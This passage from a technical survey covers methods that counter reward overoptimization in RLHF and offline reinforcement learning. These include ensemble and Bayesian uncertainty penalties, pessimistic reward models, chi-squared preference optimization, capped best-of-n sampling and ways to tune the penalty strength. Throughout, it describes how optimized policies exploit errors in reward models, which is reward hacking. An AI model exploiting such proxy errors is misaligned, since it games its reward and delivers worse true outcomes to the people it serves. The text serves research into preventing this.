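If all ten models gave another response a score of 0.3, the suspect response would beat it at β = 10 and lose to it at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives the suspect response a value of −2.60, although no model scored it below −1. No weighted average of the ten scores can be that low, and the exact formula never goes below the lowest score.

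The derivation does not by itself favor pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also treat the choice of policy as Bayesian inference, which gives β log E[exp(r/β)]. This formula raises the reward of uncertain responses, and with β = 1 the suspect response gets a reward of 0.81. Designers choose the pessimistic version because they expect the optimizer to exploit errors in the reward model.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of the KL penalty as β, which would remove the need to tune λ. With the coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, but their best results for best-of-n came with λ = 0.5. The theory allows the two coefficients to differ, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for poorly calibrated uncertainty. They report no experiments, so the suggested default remains untested.

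Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of a variance estimate from K models is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71 percent for five models. Reducing it to 20 percent takes 51 models.

As with two Q-networks, some candidates receive almost no penalty by chance. With five independent, normally distributed scores per candidate, the estimated variance is less than a tenth of the true variance for about 18 of every 1,000 equally uncertain candidates. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the further terms are even harder to estimate.

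### Cheaper ensembles

According to *RewardUQ*, most approaches still use a single point estimate of reward. One obstacle to replacing it is the added computing time. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that an ensemble of four reward models, each with 1.1 billion parameters, took about four times as long as a single model both to train and to score responses.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed for training by leaving the pretrained weights fixed and training small additional matrices, often with less than 1 percent as many parameters. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimate uncertainty poorly, and suspected that their members are too similar.

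They therefore stack the members' matrices and reward a high ratio of the stacked matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, to its overall size. For two members with one row each, both of length 1, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular. But different weights can still produce the same errors, since all the members share one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues found this limitation in ensembles that vary only the fine-tuning seed.

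Zhai and colleagues add the uncertainty penalty to the KL penalty because the KL penalty can fail on individual bad responses. For a single response, the KL penalty is proportional to log(new probability / base probability). If a bad response has a probability of 2 percent under the base policy and 1 percent under the new one, this logarithm is −0.69, so the penalty becomes a bonus. If the reward model also overrates the response, training pushes its probability back up. An uncertainty penalty can still lower the response's score if the ensemble's scores for it vary.

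Both full and LoRA ensembles need extra memory and computing time. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes an uncertainty estimate meant to be added to any trained reward model.

### Uncertainty from a single model

A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. The network turns each response into a vector of features z, and the final layer computes a linear score θ · z. Instead of one best θ, the method keeps an approximate normal distribution over the values of θ that fit the data. In a common simplification, the standard deviation of a response's score is

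√(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where H adds up (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over all comparisons, plus a multiple of the identity matrix. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses. The formula has the same form as the linear margin in pessimistic value iteration.

Uncertainty shrinks only for features on which the compared responses differed. Suppose one feature measures length and another measures the use of lists. If many of the compared pairs differ in length but none differ in their use of lists, the effect of lists stays as uncertain as it was at the start. The method can detect this gap in the data even though no models disagree. But it cannot separate two responses with identical features, and it assigns low uncertainty to an annotator bias that appears in many comparisons.

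*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that applied a similar approximation to LoRA matrices and used the resulting uncertainty to reduce overoptimization in best-of-n sampling.

*RewardUQ* compares a Bayesian last layer with ensembles of small output networks, LoRA ensembles, and dropout, which produces varied predictions by randomly switching off parts of one network. It tests whether each method gives high confidence to correct predictions and low confidence to wrong ones. The Bayesian layer performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of output networks did better on one of three training datasets.

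The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the features fixed did much better when the network had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. These tests used a fixed benchmark and did not optimize a policy against the scores, so they do not show whether the uncertainty estimates stay reliable under optimization.

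### Merging models into one

Designers can also average the weights of several reward models. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single one, but it gives only one score, so there is no disagreement between scores to subtract. Merging may reduce errors that differ between the models, but it does not make the score pessimistic.

Fu and Xue make eight copies of some layers of one reward model, train them on preferences so that seven of them can specialize, and merge them into layers of the original size. Training took about twice as long as for a single model, but scoring took the same time. In reinforcement learning with a policy of 1.1 billion parameters, their best version generally achieved higher gold reward than four-model ensembles using the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. It also did better than WARM, which averages the weights of whole reward models, but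 its own gold reward still declined after a peak.

With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, policies trained on the best merged model beat those trained on the ensemble's mean in 22.0 percent of comparisons, lost in 17.6 percent, and tied in the rest. Against policies trained on the ensemble's minimum, they won 28.3 percent and lost 11.5 percent. The mean was thus the strongest ensemble rule here, as it usually was for Eisenstein and colleagues.

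### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, avoid estimating uncertainty altogether. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

1. For each prompt, draw 64 responses from the base policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Measure how far its score exceeds that of a response from a reference policy.
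3. Adjust the reward model to reduce this gap while still fitting the human comparisons.

Like conservative Q-learning, PET lowers the scores of responses that an optimizer would favor and raises those of familiar ones. The reward model must still fit the comparisons, which limits how far the scores can move. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with the resulting reward model does nearly as well as best-of-n with any other reward model whose choices the data covers. The proof assumes the true reward is among the functions the model can represent. If rewards lie between −R and R, the bound contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², which is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the bound is often too loose to be useful.

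Xu and colleagues tested PET on Reddit summaries, using models with 1 billion parameters. Another language model judged how often the policy's summaries beat human ones after reinforcement learning:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the one trained on PET did not. But PET's best result was only 0.6 points higher than that of the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The gap was larger, 98.3 to 91.8, in a test where policies had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. The judge in that test had also supplied the training labels.

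Xu and colleagues take the PET policy's high divergence from the reference policy, about ten times that of the policies trained with a KL penalty, as evidence that KL penalties exclude good policies. If the aim is conservatism, the divergence is also a reason for caution, because the safety of such unfamiliar behavior depends almost entirely on how well the reward model generalizes.

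## Pessimism built into the training loss or the sampling rule

Xu and colleagues' PET makes a reward model pessimistic without computing an uncertainty for each response. Other methods achieve a similar effect through the loss that trains the policy or the rule that picks a response.

### The worst reward that fits the comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied rewards of the form θ · z, where z is a vector of known features of a response. Maximum likelihood gives a best estimate θ̂. A confidence set then collects every θ that fits the comparisons nearly as well:

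(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂) ≤ c².

As in the Bayesian last layer, H records how the compared responses differed. Each policy is judged by the lowest reward that any θ in the set gives it. If z̄ is the policy's average feature vector, measured from a fixed reference point, this worst case is

θ̂ · z̄ − c√(z̄ᵀH⁻¹z̄).

For example, suppose both features have an estimated weight of 1, c is 1, and H is diagonal, with an entry of 100 for the first feature and 1 for the second. A policy with z̄ = (1, 0) has an estimated reward of 1 and a worst case of 0.90. A policy with z̄ = (0.5, 1) has a higher estimate, 1.5, but a worst case of 0.50, because the comparisons provide little information about the second feature.

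Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) report in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this method needs the data to cover only the comparison policy, while ordinary reward optimization needs it to cover every policy. The proof is limited to linear models, so it does not apply directly to language models.

### From a worst-case reward to an imitation loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the confidence set with a softer rule. An adversary may choose any reward function r, but it pays for fitting the comparisons badly. The policy π solves

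max over π of min over r of {η · (E_π[r] − E_b[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)) + L(r)}.

Here π₀ is the base policy, L(r) is the usual loss on the comparisons, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. The formula subtracts the average reward of a baseline b because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. The baseline can be the preferred responses in the dataset.

Four steps turn this into an ordinary training loss:

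1. Swap the maximum and the minimum. This is valid if the class of reward functions is convex, for example.
2. Solve for the policy. For a given r, the best one is π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Its value, after the KL penalty, is β log Z.
3. Rearrange this formula to get r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting it into −E_b[r] + β log Z cancels log Z and leaves −β · E_b[log π(y)], plus a constant.
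4. Make the same substitution in L(r). Only differences in reward matter there, so log Z cancels again.

The policy therefore minimizes

L(β log(π/π₀)) − ηβ · E_b[log π(y)].

The first term is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The second is an imitation loss, which makes the baseline's responses more likely.

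Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three responses, a, b and c, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The base policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the training data contain one comparison, in which a is preferred to b. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's. The loss is lowest when b has probability 0, regardless of how the rest is divided between a and c, so a policy trained with DPO may choose c half the time. With the imitation loss, the policy puts all the probability on a.

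In tests with two models of about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 judged the new method's responses better than DPO's 56 percent of the time for one model and 54 percent for the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples and has a standard error of about 4 points, so the advantage is uncertain. Huang and colleagues also prove that the method's guarantee can fail when the set of possible policies is not convex, which is the case for neural networks.

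### What a KL penalty lets through

DPO already contains a KL penalty, but this can permit a very large increase in the probability of a rare response. Consider two changes to a base policy:

| Change in one response's probability | Ratio | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 70% | 1.4 | 0.082 | 0.16 |
| From 0.0001% to 1% | 10,000 | 0.082 | 100 |

In both cases, the remaining probability shrinks proportionally. The KL divergence is the same because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. The chi-squared divergence, which also appears in the analysis of conservative Q-learning, averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1.

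The ratio matters because it determines how much a rare error can affect the new policy. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most

ε · √(1 + χ²).

Suppose the rare response in the table is overrated by 10 and every other score is exact. Then ε is 0.01, and the second change raises the average error to 0.1, almost exactly the limit. After the first change, the average error cannot exceed 0.011.

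Subtracting (β/2)χ² from the proxy reward is therefore a form of pessimism. With β = ε, the penalized score of any policy exceeds its true reward by at most ε. But ε can be hard to measure. A test on 10,000 base responses would miss the overrated response 99 percent of the time, and the reward model would then seem perfect.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty is enough depends partly on how often very large reward errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true reward. If errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true reward than the base policy.

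For example, suppose the chance that a base response is overrated by more than x is 1/x³. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ responses. A policy that produces such responses once in every 1,000 gains at least 1,000 in average proxy reward, while its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.034. The other 99.9 percent of its responses are no better than before. The chi-squared divergence is about 10¹², so a chi-squared penalty would outweigh the gain unless its coefficient were tiny.

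With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 500,000. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future reward sources may have heavy-tailed error, since heavy tails are common in real-world applications.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

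Huang and colleagues build the stronger penalty into DPO by changing one function. Where DPO uses log z, with z the ratio of a response's new probability to its base probability, their method (χPO) uses

z + log z.

The first term comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires. Suppose β = 0.1 and one response should score 1 point higher than another whose probability has not changed. DPO makes the better response about 22,000 times as likely as before, while χPO makes it only about 9 times as likely.

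In an example based on theirs, a safe response is worth 0.5 and has a base probability of 50 percent. Two rare responses, worth 1 and 0, have 0.5 percent each, and a worthless one has the remaining 49 percent. With 100 comparisons, there is about a 13 percent chance that neither rare response appears, and the learner may then mistake the worthless rare response for the excellent one. If it does, the average true rewards with β = 0.1 are as follows:

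- The base policy gets 0.26.
- DPO gets 0.20, because it picks the overrated response 60 percent of the time.
- χPO gets 0.47, because it picks the safe response 93 percent of the time.

The best β would raise DPO's result to 0.42, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder problem in which no β works well for DPO.

χPO provably performs nearly as well as any policy π that the data covers well. Coverage is measured by the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses from π, which equals 1 + χ². The bound on the performance gap shrinks as 1/√n with n preference comparisons but grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The guarantee also requires that the model can represent the ideal penalized policy.

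In tests on Reddit summaries, GPT-4o judged how often responses from a model with 1 billion parameters beat a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference at the standard setting (first row) is within the margin of error. χPO's main advantage is that its win rate falls much less when training is too long or the penalty is too weak, although it still fell after four passes with β = 0.05.

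### Penalizing the states a policy reaches

In tasks with many steps, slightly different actions can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare policies by occupancy, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ under the base policy. If gains over the base policy are measured in standard deviations of each reward, then

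true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

where χ² compares the two policies' occupancies. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. With χ² = 4, the same proxy gain guarantees nothing, because the bound falls to −0.25.

The bound holds whatever causes the errors, including a badly designed reward. But designers have to know how well their reward correlates with a true reward that they usually cannot observe, and the new policy must do only what the base policy could do.

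Occupancy has no simple formula in large problems, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and use its output to estimate the divergence. One of their tests simulates insulin treatment, with a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. True rewards, in thousands, were:

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −599.0 |
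| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Penalizing occupancy instead of actions mattered much more here than the choice of divergence. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, so they show what each method can achieve when well tuned.

For a language model that gives one response per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy to matter more as language models act over many turns.

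### Close to an imitator that is itself uncertain

A penalty on distance from a base policy is only as safe as that policy. For language models, the base policy is usually a network trained on limited data to imitate people, so in a new situation it may assign some probability to acts those people would never choose.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL limit becomes unreliable for advanced agents. If the imitator gives an unwanted act a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that always does it has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the imitator. This divergence depends only on the probability the imitator gives the act, not on how bad the act is or whether the people being imitated would ever have done it.

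A chi-squared penalty raises the divergence to 999, but it still penalizes the unwanted act and a harmless one equally if the imitator gives them the same low probability. Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the base. It gives each act the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. An act therefore has a base probability of zero if any plausible model assigns it zero.

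### Why best-of-n degrades as n grows

Best-of-n raises a response's probability by at most a factor of n, so the squared ratio of its probability to the base's, averaged under the base, is at most n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on best-of-n's responses is therefore at most √n · ε. This limit grows with n, but a small n may miss good responses. To compete with a policy whose coverage coefficient (again the average ratio) is C, n must be large compared with C.

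Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze this trade-off. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss is at most about

C/n + √n · ε.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest at n ≈ 160, where it is 0.19. At n = 10,000, it is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

They propose a sampler that applies the chi-squared penalty when the model responds, with no further training:

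1. Draw n responses from the base policy and score them.
2. Give each response the weight max(0, (score − t)/β), choosing the threshold t so that the weights average 1.
3. Accept each response with a probability proportional to its weight, and return one that is accepted.

The resulting policy approximately maximizes the proxy reward minus (β/2)χ². Drawing more responses makes the approximation more accurate but does not increase search pressure, because β limits how far any response's probability can rise. With a suitable β, the loss is of order √C · ε, or about 0.03 in the same example.

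In the five-output example from the section on quantilization, best-of-n reached a peak true reward of 0.68 at n = 8 and fell to 0.29 at n = 100. With β = 0.05 and many samples, the pessimistic sampler has a threshold of 0.576. It picks c 72 percent of the time, d 24 percent and e 4 percent, for a true reward of 0.75. With β = 0.001, it picks only d and e, and its true reward is 0.26. The sampler removes the danger of a large n, but it can still overoptimize if β is too small.

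### Hedging against the proxy

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* instead tunes the sampling rule using a set of responses with known true rewards. It proves that, as n increases, the true reward of best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or reverses only once. If it rises and then falls, the best n is at the peak.

The method, HedgeTune, converts each proxy score to a percentile u among base responses and estimates the true reward R(u) at each percentile. For best-of-n, the peak is where

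∫ R(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This is the point where the derivative of the expected true reward with respect to n is zero. For example, let R(u) = u − u²⁰/2, so that true reward rises until about the 89th percentile and then falls to 0.5. The best n is 8, with an average true reward of 0.75. At n = 100, the average is 0.57.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n by adjusting how heavily it weights high scores until true reward and proxy percentile are uncorrelated among the selected responses. In a synthetic test where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5 percent of responses, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

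The paper also introduces best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random. When proxy scores are converted to percentiles, this method closely approximates the best policy for a given KL divergence. All these methods need true-reward scores for calibration, for example from a stronger but more expensive judge. HedgeTune therefore corrects measured errors, but not errors that the judge also makes or that do not appear in the calibration responses.

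### Requiring several policies to agree

χPO assumes that the responses in the dataset came from the base policy. This is often false, because developers train small models on responses from larger ones whose probabilities they cannot see. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, show how this can make the chi-squared penalty fail. In their test with three actions, the best action made up 93 percent of the data but had a base probability of only 0.025 percent. χPO treated its high estimated reward as untrustworthy and chose a worse action.

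Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L parts and trains a DPO-like policy on each. It also shrinks the reward differences each policy infers, and shrinks them more where there is less data. In the theoretical version, three wins in four comparisons count as three in six, which reduces the inferred difference from 1.10 to 0. With 300 wins in 400, the difference falls only from 1.10 to 1.08.

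To respond, PEPO gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the L policies assigns to it, after a correction for each policy's constant offset. Suppose that, after this correction, three policies give the following probabilities:

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Lowest | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 67% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 17% |
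| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 17% |

The second policy gives C its highest probability, but PEPO rarely picks C because the other policies give it low probabilities. An exact sampler draws a response from one policy, then accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any of the policies gives that response, divided by the probability from the policy that produced it. More disagreement between the policies leads to more rejections, and Barla and colleagues suggest that the system could answer "I do not know" after too many rejections.

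As with lower confidence bounds, the guarantee requires the data to cover only the comparison policy π*. Coverage is measured by the average of π*(y)/π_data(y) over responses drawn from π*, where π_data is the unknown distribution that produced the data. But the proof applies only when a table can hold every prompt and response, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which for language is too large for the bound to be useful.

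On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, PEPO beat the initial Llama model 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent for χPO and 69.7 percent for DPO with an imitation loss. With Mistral, the win rates were 87.2, 82.8 and 72.4 percent. These tests used a faster version that combines the policies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so they did not test the exact rule in the proof.

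The experiments also needed fewer policies than the theory prescribes. For one prompt with 20 possible responses and 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires 32 policies, but three worked best in a test of that size. The language-model runs needed only two or three. Adding more policies lowered performance in some cases because each had less data to learn from.

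## Choosing the strength of the penalty

Every pessimistic method has a penalty strength that its designers must choose, such as the multiplier λ on ensemble disagreement, α in conservative Q-learning, or the coefficient β of a KL penalty. The right value depends on how wrong the estimates are. Suppose an ensemble's predictions have a standard deviation of 1, but its actual errors have a standard deviation of 3. With λ = 2, the penalized score lies below the true value about 75 percent of the time, not the 98 percent the designers might expect. They would need λ = 6 to reach 98 percent.

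In offline learning, designers cannot choose the penalty's strength by deploying policies trained with different penalties and comparing the results. The range of candidates can be wide. The search in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers seven values of α, from 0.1 to 10, and eight values of a second setting, for 56 combinations in total.

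### Margins from theory

Formulas such as Hoeffding's inequality set the margin without tuning, but the margin is often too large to be useful in tasks with many steps, and the formulas' assumptions rarely hold for neural networks.

In *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, Guo (2026) subtracts from each Q-value a multiple of the standard deviation that a probabilistic model assigns to it. Guo cautions that the result is a valid lower confidence bound only if the corresponding statistical assumptions hold. The rule λ = 1/(2β) for reward models would also avoid tuning, but it has no experimental support yet.

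### Estimating results from the log

Off-policy evaluation uses logged data to estimate the return that a new policy would get. Designers could train one policy for each penalty strength and deploy the one with the highest estimated return. An early large study, *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020), found that offline algorithms are sensitive to their settings. However, a careful choice of algorithm and evaluation method made it possible to rank the resulting policies reliably, even in long tasks with camera images as input.

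*Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) points out that the methods used to evaluate policies often have settings of their own, which must also be chosen. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) proves that in the worst case, choosing the best policy takes about as much data as estimating a policy's value.

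The proof turns a method for choosing policies into a method for evaluating them. To find the value of a policy π, it adds a first step at which the agent can either take a known reward r and stop, or continue with π. If continuing is the better choice, π is worth more than r. Each repetition with a new r can halve the range of possible values for π, so ten repetitions can shrink it by a factor of about 1,000. Without further assumptions, the number of recorded episodes needed grows at least as fast as A^(H−1) for A actions and H steps. With four actions and ten steps, A^(H−1) is 262,144.

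Selection methods also performed poorly in practice. Liu and colleagues trained 90 policies on Atari data with conservative Q-learning, varying α and the length of training. They then estimated each policy's return by fitted Q evaluation, which learns Q-values for a fixed policy from the log, but the estimates ranked the policies badly. In another test on two Atari games, no selection method consistently beat a random choice.

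In smaller control tasks, fitted Q evaluation often failed because it greatly overestimated the value of one candidate policy. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, since the designers are choosing the policy with the highest estimated value. They can therefore select a penalty strength whose policy scores well because of errors in the evaluation.

Another option is to pick the Q-function that best satisfies the Bellman equation on the data. Liu and colleagues developed a version that uses held-out data to choose its own settings, but it needs a nearly optimal Q-function among the candidates. A candidate equal to 100 times the optimal Q-function ranks all actions correctly but has a huge Bellman error, so the method may reject it in favor of a worse one. In the small control tasks, the most consistent approach was to shortlist ten policies by fitted Q evaluation, then choose among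 them by Bellman error.

Some designers use the learned Q-values themselves to compare settings. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of how long buses should wait at stops to stay evenly spaced, the average Q-value at the end of training had a rank correlation of 0.67 with actual return. But a weaker penalty usually raises the Q-values whether or not the policy improves, so choosing the penalty with the highest average can lead to too little pessimism.

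### Signs of too little and too much

Training curves also contain information about the penalty. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe what to look for in conservative Q-learning:

| | α too small | α too large |
|---|---|---|
| Average Q-value of logged actions | Does not fall during training | Rises, then falls |
| Q-values of penalized actions relative to logged ones | Stay high | Become very low |
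| Resulting behavior | Chooses unlogged actions with overestimated values | Stays close to the logged policy, with similar or worse results |

A large α lowers the average because the penalty reduces the values of the actions the policy is most likely to take, and Bellman updates pass these low values back to the logged actions. Eventually the logged actions have the highest values, so the policy imitates them.

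The same curves can have other causes. A rise and fall may mean the Q-network has overfitted a small dataset, and persistently large errors may mean the networks are too small. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend fixing these network problems first and changing α only if the pattern remains. If α is too small, they suggest raising it until the penalized actions have lower average values than the logged ones.

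Tests on real robots show why the order matters. On two tasks, placing a lid on a pot and opening a drawer, the Q-values did not fall and the errors were large, which would also happen if α were too small. The robot failed all 12 trials of each task. With a larger policy network and α still at 1, it placed the lid in 9 trials and opened the drawer in 8.

On a third task, picking up an object and placing it, the average Q-value rose and then fell. Kumar and colleagues recommend stopping near the peak. The policy from that point succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, and three later policies succeeded in 4, 4 and 2. The trend supports the recommendation, but the samples are small. If two policies were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 7 against 4 would favor the earlier one about 17 percent of the time.

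All these robot tests used α = 1, so they support the advice about networks and stopping more directly than the advice about α. Kumar and colleagues expect α to need tuning mainly when the data is very diverse or comes from a narrow expert policy.

### Trials in the real environment

A few trials in the environment measure a policy's actual return, including the effects of errors that no estimate from the log would reveal. According to Liu and colleagues, most papers on offline reinforcement learning report results for the best settings, chosen by testing policies in the environment. Published scores therefore often depend on testing that designers of a real system may not be able to do.

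Comparing policies can also take many trials. To distinguish a success rate of 70 percent from one of 60 percent, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, designers need about 360 trials of each policy. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a policy causes an accident once in 1,000 runs, 100 trials will include no accident about 90 percent of the time. Trials are therefore better for detecting a penalty that makes the system useless than for showing that a weak penalty is safe.

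### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction uses held-out errors to set a threshold with a known coverage rate. Suppose a designer sorts 1,000 held-out errors from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it has at least a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the 901st. This holds whatever the distribution is.

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, adds this to implicit Q-learning, which estimates each state's value from its logged actions only. The procedure is as follows:

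1. Hold out 20 percent of the recorded steps, and on each one measure |r + γV(s′) − V(s)|, where V is the ensemble's average value estimate.
2. Find the threshold that a chosen share of these errors stay below.
3. Divide the ensemble's standard deviation at each state by this threshold.
4. Where the result is high, set the state's value closer to that of an average logged action. Where it is low, set the value closer to that of the best one.

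Dividing by the threshold makes disagreement comparable across tasks. In an ablation on four datasets, this scaling raised the average score from 45.2 to 59.4, with most of the gain coming from one Hopper dataset.

Calibration does not validate the penalty, however. Upadhyay describes the threshold as a global scale factor, not a guarantee for each state. Calibration measures whether the values are consistent from one step to the next, not whether they are accurate. If every value were 50 too high and γ were 0.99, the quantity inside the absolute value would change by only 0.5. The coverage rate applies to logged steps, but the policy may visit other states.

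Calibration does not remove the tuning problem either. UNIQ also subtracts κ times the ensemble's standard deviation from the values used in training, and no single κ worked for every task:

| κ | Hopper, mediocre policy | Hopper, training history | Walker2d, mediocre policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 |
| 0.5 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 |
| 1 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 |

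These scores come from single runs. Two nominally identical runs with κ = 0 differed by 7.8 points on Walker2d, so the smaller differences may be noise. The collapse on the Hopper training history is too large to be noise. Upadhyay chose κ for each task from held-out data, which brings back the problems of off-policy evaluation.

### The case for no penalty

If the right penalty is so hard to find, designers might do better without one. Ni and colleagues make this argument, starting with the test in which the data covers only one of two actions. Each action, or arm, gives a reward of 1 or 0. The logged arm gives 1 half the time, the other arm's rate is unknown, and the agent has 100 pulls. The predictions of an ensemble trained on the log differed about ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the logged one, so a heavily penalized agent never tried it.

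An alternative is to maximize the average return over plausible models, with a policy that remembers its earlier rewards and can adapt to them. For example, suppose the agent pulls the unseen arm ten times, then correctly identifies the better arm and pulls only that one. If the unseen arm gives a point 20 percent of the time, the agent loses 3 points out of an expected 50 by trying it. If it gives a point 80 percent of the time, the agent gains 30. Exploration is worth the risk here because a bad pull loses little and the agent has many pulls left to use what it learns.

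NEUBAY, the version for larger tasks, trains an ensemble of 100 dynamics models. Each simulated rollout uses one of them from start to finish, so over many rollouts the policy learns to act well under different models. A rollout continues until the ensemble's disagreement exceeds its highest level on the logged data, or until the episode ends. NEUBAY therefore uses uncertainty to limit the length of rollouts, but doesn't penalize the reward.

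Long rollouts also limit overestimation. After H simulated steps, the training target consists of H predicted rewards plus γ^H times the estimated value of the last state. With γ = 0.99, 95 percent of any error in that value remains in the target after 5 steps, but only 8 percent after 256. Short rollouts bring back the overestimation that made several model-based methods fail even with a perfect simulator. When Ni and colleagues instead stopped rollouts once disagreement exceeded its 90th percentile on the logged data, the average score on 12 robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

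The results on 33 datasets depended on the quality of the logged behavior and on how varied it was:

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY did worst on narrow data from a fairly competent policy, the kind of data designers often have when they want a system to stay close to accepted practice. On average, it trailed the best conservative method that also uses a dynamics model in all four groups of tasks, by 3.5 points on the main robot benchmark and by 36 in the mazes. Only three of its seven records were statistically significant.

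Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY, with λ multiplying the disagreement relative to its average on the dataset:

| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot movement, D4RL (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Robot movement, NeoRL (9) | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
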